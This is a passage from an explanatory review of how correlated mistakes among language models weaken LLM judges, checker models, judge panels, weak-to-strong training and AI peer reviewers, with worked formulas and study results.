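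Huh and colleagues expect larger models to invent fewer falsehoods if the training data describe the world well enough. But they also expect these models' biases to reflect those in the data more accurately, instead of exaggerating them. Two models that faithfully learn the same biased data will make the same mistakes. Convergence of representations is then a step between the data and the answers, rather than a separate cause of those mistakes. Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlap in training data and tasks makes representations more similar, which fits this order.

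The shared bias could also come from training on the same post-training data, learning from the same teacher model, or wrong answer keys. Any of these would have the same effect in the formula.

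## What shared mistakes do when one model checks another

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers, label training data, approve or reject claims, and review research. In each job, a checker that would have made the same mistake is likely to miss it. The harm depends on how often the models err and on what happens when they disagree.

### Judges and the models they resemble

The simplest judge answers the test questions itself and marks another model right whenever their answers match. Kim and colleagues tried this on both leaderboards, using the most accurate model from each company or architecture as a judge. Such a judge accepts wrong answers that it also gives, and rejects right answers to questions that it gets wrong. The error in the grade is therefore

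judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share that only the graded model gets right

Suppose the judge gets 160 of 200 questions right and marks another model's answer correct when it matches the judge's own. A weak model with 50% accuracy gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 18 questions and is right on 10 that the judge misses, so the judge grades it at 54%, 4 points too high. A strong model with 95% accuracy gives the same wrong answer as the judge on only 4 questions and is right on 34 that the judge misses, so the judge grades it at 80%, 15 points too low. The gap between the two models shrinks from 45 points to 26.

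Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of stronger ones. In some cases, they overstated the accuracy of models from their own company by much more.

A judge usually reads an answer and decides whether it is right. Goel and colleagues tested nine such judges, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 39 models. They used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options, and every model answered each question both with and without the options. The judges marked the free-text answers without seeing an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and to measure its similarity to the judge with CAPA.

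Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Differences in accuracy explain much of this, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers right but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

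The control for accuracy is imperfect, because a model can do better or worse without answer options than its multiple-choice score suggests. The result also doesn't show whether the judges approved mistakes they would have made themselves or preferred a familiar style of answer. Testing the judges only on wrong answers would help separate these explanations. If they approve a wrong answer more often when they chose the same option themselves, shared mistakes are at least part of the cause.

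### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Similarity may also limit what one model can learn from another. In weak-to-strong training, researchers tune a small model (the supervisor) for a task, then train a larger model (the student) on its labels. The student can become more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues used this method in the experiment that showed how students copy errors, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors. Training on correct labels instead raised it to 86.3%.

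The students gained most on tasks where they initially differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained. Some of that could still reflect the student's starting point, because a student that begins close to guessing has a low CAPA with any supervisor and a lot of room to improve.

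Other results suggest that students acquire knowledge that only the supervisor had. On questions that the supervisor got right but the copies trained on correct labels got wrong, the students were right 42% of the time. Some of those answers would have changed with any retraining, so the supervisor's contribution is smaller than 42%. Goel and colleagues caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the smaller gains. Showing this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, which is an open problem.

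### When both models accept a false claim

Gorbett and colleagues studied a simple form of checking in which two models separately judge whether the same claim is true. They call it false agreement when both accept a false claim. A user who investigates only disagreements will miss these errors.

The formula given earlier for the joint failure rate also gives the rate of false agreement, and it follows from the definition of correlation. For each false claim, record a 1 for a model that accepts it and a 0 for a model that rejects it. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the covariance of their records is the rate at which both accept, minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of each record is √(p(1 − p)). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so

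false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a company wants a second model to check one that accepts 10% of false claims. If the second model also accepts 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.36 × 0.09 ≈ 4.2% of false claims. The table compares this checker with three others.

| Second model | Its error rate | Error correlation | Product of error rates | Correlation term | False agreement |
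|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Another family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Another family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.9% |

Switching to an equally accurate model from another family helps, but the benefit disappears if the new model's error rate is 15%. A more accurate model from the same family is the best choice here. Accuracy has such a large effect because the error rates appear in both terms of the formula, while the correlation appears in only one.

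The table gives the average correlations from one of the two methods Gorbett and colleagues used to read a model's judgment. With that method, false agreement was less than one percentage point lower across families than within them. With the other method, false agreement rose from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them, even though the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35.

Two of the five families had only one model in the study, so those two models appear only in cross-family pairs. They were less accurate than average, which made pairing across families look worse. Without them, the first method still gives 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and the second gives 8.4% for both. For the first method, the correlation term is lower across families than within them (3.8% versus 4.9%), while the product of the error rates is slightly higher (5.1% versus 4.9%).

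Correlation still accounts for about half of false agreement in these data, but choosing a checker from a different brand isn't a reliable way to get a much lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues recommend choosing a checker by measuring both its accuracy and its shared errors on data like those it will have to check.

Accuracy also mattered more than diversity in a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which firms ranked applicants with language models. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. Among the options that used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one. In a separate test, each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews even when the firms used a random mix of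 models, whereas 0.3% would have got none if each firm had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job. When each firm could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the most popular candidates could choose among offers.

### What internal activations add

A model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a text, might be used to detect that a claim is false even when the model answers that it is true. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using the activations. They used two kinds of probe: one compares a claim's activations with the averages for true and false claims, and the other is a logistic regression.

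Probes produced less false agreement than the models' plain yes-or-no answers. With plain answers, both models accepted 30.2% of false claims, partly because many models tend to answer "yes". When the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that the answers accepted claims as often as the first type of probe, false agreement fell to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes.

Nearly all of this improvement came from higher accuracy. The product of the error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without such training or time to reason.

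Shared errors are hard to detect without knowing which claims are true, but contradictions reveal some of them. For example, if two models each accept both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, they share at least one error, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is false. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the contradictions show that they share at least six errors. The contradictions don't reveal the other four shared errors, because in those pairs at least one model accepts only the false claim.

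The method therefore gives only a minimum for the share of false claims among those both models accept. On three datasets, that minimum was 2% to 11%, while the actual share was 8% to 37%. The method reveals least about models that answer consistently, because they can reject the true claim and accept the false one without contradicting themselves.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to pick out the false claims among those that both models accept. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on data like its training data, but only about 64% of the time on new datasets. Using both models' activations was no better than using one model's. An ordinary logistic probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, scored 90% where the classifier scored 82%, so a more accurate reader was again the best way to find errors that two weak readers share.

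### Nine judges and about two votes

Many developers use a panel of judges instead of a single checker. Kohli expresses the value of a panel as an effective number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. With k correlated votes, the variance of the average is (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k times that of one vote. Setting this equal to 1/n and solving for n gives the formula. For Kohli's nine judges, with their average correlation of 0.391, the result is

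9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges would barely help. With the same correlation, the effective number of votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, and five judges already provide almost two. Using only the most accurate judge from each of the seven developers gives 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

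On Kohli's main dataset of sentence pairs, the panel of judges was right on 72.0% of the items by majority vote, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But nobody can identify the best judge without some correct answers to compare with. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the main dataset, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

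The effective number of votes does not distinguish shared misconceptions from difficult items. Kohli simulated independent judges with the real panel's error rates on easy, medium and hard items, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the real panel and fully independent judges, or 14% when the items were divided into finer difficulty groups. But Kohli sorted the items by how much people disagreed about them, which may not match how hard they are for models.

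People did better by the same measure. Each item came with labels from 100 human annotators, and Kohli drew ten of these labels at random to form a panel. The human panel had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the judges.

This comparison favours people in two ways. Drawing labels at random for each item breaks up any habits that particular annotators share across items, so the simulated panel may be more independent than a real one. The answer key is also the majority vote of the same 100 people, so if the models consistently interpret a borderline sentence differently from the crowd, that counts as a shared error even if their interpretation is reasonable. The models' number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguous items don't fully explain the low number.

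### What agreement and disagreement still reveal

Disagreement among correlated judges can still help identify likely errors. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, far more than the 0.02% expected from independent judges. But when at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time. Checking every item on which the judges disagreed would catch about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would mean checking 68% of the items.

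Agreement is less informative when it comes from one model answering repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* mainly tests this case, with 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the GPQA science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated itself less, and its consistency better predicted whether it was right.

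Repetition was more useful for saving computation. If a program stops sampling once the answers agree, it needs about 20 samples per question instead of 50, without making more errors. This works because the extra samples would rarely change the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The paper compared models from different companies on only 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models gave the same answer to between 48% and 63% of them. Given the paper's counts of matching errors, roughly 20% to 45% of these shared answers were wrong, depending on the Claude model. GPT-4.1 alone was wrong about half the time on a nearly identical set, so its answers were probably more reliable when a Claude model agreed, but many were still wrong.

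A second model can also provide a warning without producing an answer of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have the second model read the first model's answer and calculate how probable each piece of it was. Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. For an answer of T pieces with probabilities q₁ to q_T, it is

perplexity = (q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T)^(−1/T)

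A two-piece answer has a perplexity of 10 if the second model assigns the pieces probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, and about 1.1 if it assigns both 0.9. A high perplexity suggests that the second model would have answered differently.

On MMLU, the second model's perplexity was higher for the first model's wrong answers than for its right ones 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first model's uncertainty about its own answers was higher for wrong ones only 59% of the time. Checkers of similar size from different families were about as effective as far stronger ones, so a checker doesn't have to be more capable to be useful on such questions. This is compatible with the later finding that switching families barely lowers false agreement, because a model of equal ability from another family can catch many errors even if one from the same family would catch nearly as many.

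The signal disappears when both models make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5 7B checked a Mistral model of the same size on trivia questions, wrong answers had the higher perplexity only 42% of the time, worse than chance. Stronger checkers did better on these questions, presumably because they knew facts that the first model didn't. Having the second model write its own answer and comparing it with the first takes more computation but can be much more effective. On grade-school math problems, that method reached 90%, compared with 62% for perplexity. All of these models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

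Agreement is harder to interpret when the task calls for judgment. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 diagnose why students made mistakes in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, the statistic that error consistency is based on. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the diagnoses two human experts had settled on. The models' majority vote scored 0.57 against the experts' diagnoses, no better than the best single model.

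The models all shared a bias, so a vote among them couldn't correct it. They too often concluded that a student misunderstood a concept, even when the student had made a simple slip or the transcript was too unclear to tell. The experts judged 21% of the excerpts impossible to diagnose, while each model did so for only 9% or 10%.

The human standard was itself uncertain, since the two experts had a kappa of 0.59 before they discussed their disagreements. Each model's agreement with their final diagnosis was about the same, so a single model may be about as reliable as a single expert on this task. But someone who sees three models agree may be much more confident than that level of reliability justifies.

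### Models that review research

Research papers rarely have a correct score, so most studies of AI reviewers measure agreement rather than shared mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared scores for 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers and 0.15 between models and humans.

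These numbers could reflect a bias the models share, or just noisier human scores. If models and people rated the same underlying quality with different amounts of random noise, the correlation between a model and a person would be about √(0.49 × 0.14) = 0.26. GPT-5.1's correlation was 0.26, which is what noise alone would produce. Claude's was only 0.12, which hints at something more than noise, but 60 papers are too few to settle the matter.

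The models may also focus on similar problems. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed 300 ICLR submissions. All three gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, so their scores carried some information about quality. The models criticised missing comparisons with earlier methods more often than human reviewers did, while humans more often raised computing costs. If several models give little weight to the same kind of problem, another model added to the panel may not raise it.

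Models may also favour research that other models wrote. Three AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) gave higher scores to papers by language models than to matched papers by people. Two human annotators then judged each of the 15 pairs with the largest score differences. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the model's paper in 10 (33.3%), a split that could easily arise by chance. Choosing the pairs with the largest differences also selects the cases where the AI reviewers were most likely to have been too generous.

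The most direct evidence comes from planting errors in papers, because the errors are then known. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each AI reviewer caught. The correlation between two reviewers' records ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. This is close to the range of 0.16 to 0.60 among Kohli's judges, whom he describes as highly correlated, although the paper emphasises how different its reviewers are. The reviewers used different instructions, procedures and models, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered. They agreed more on which papers were difficult than on which errors to flag.

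How serious such a correlation is depends on how people use the reviews. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of the errors in a paper, and a scientist looks into everything that either one flags. If the reviewers miss errors independently, they catch 75% between them. With a correlation of 0.2 they catch 70%, and with 0.54 about 62%. Even the most similar pair would be clearly better than one reviewer, as long as the scientist has time to check the false alarms.
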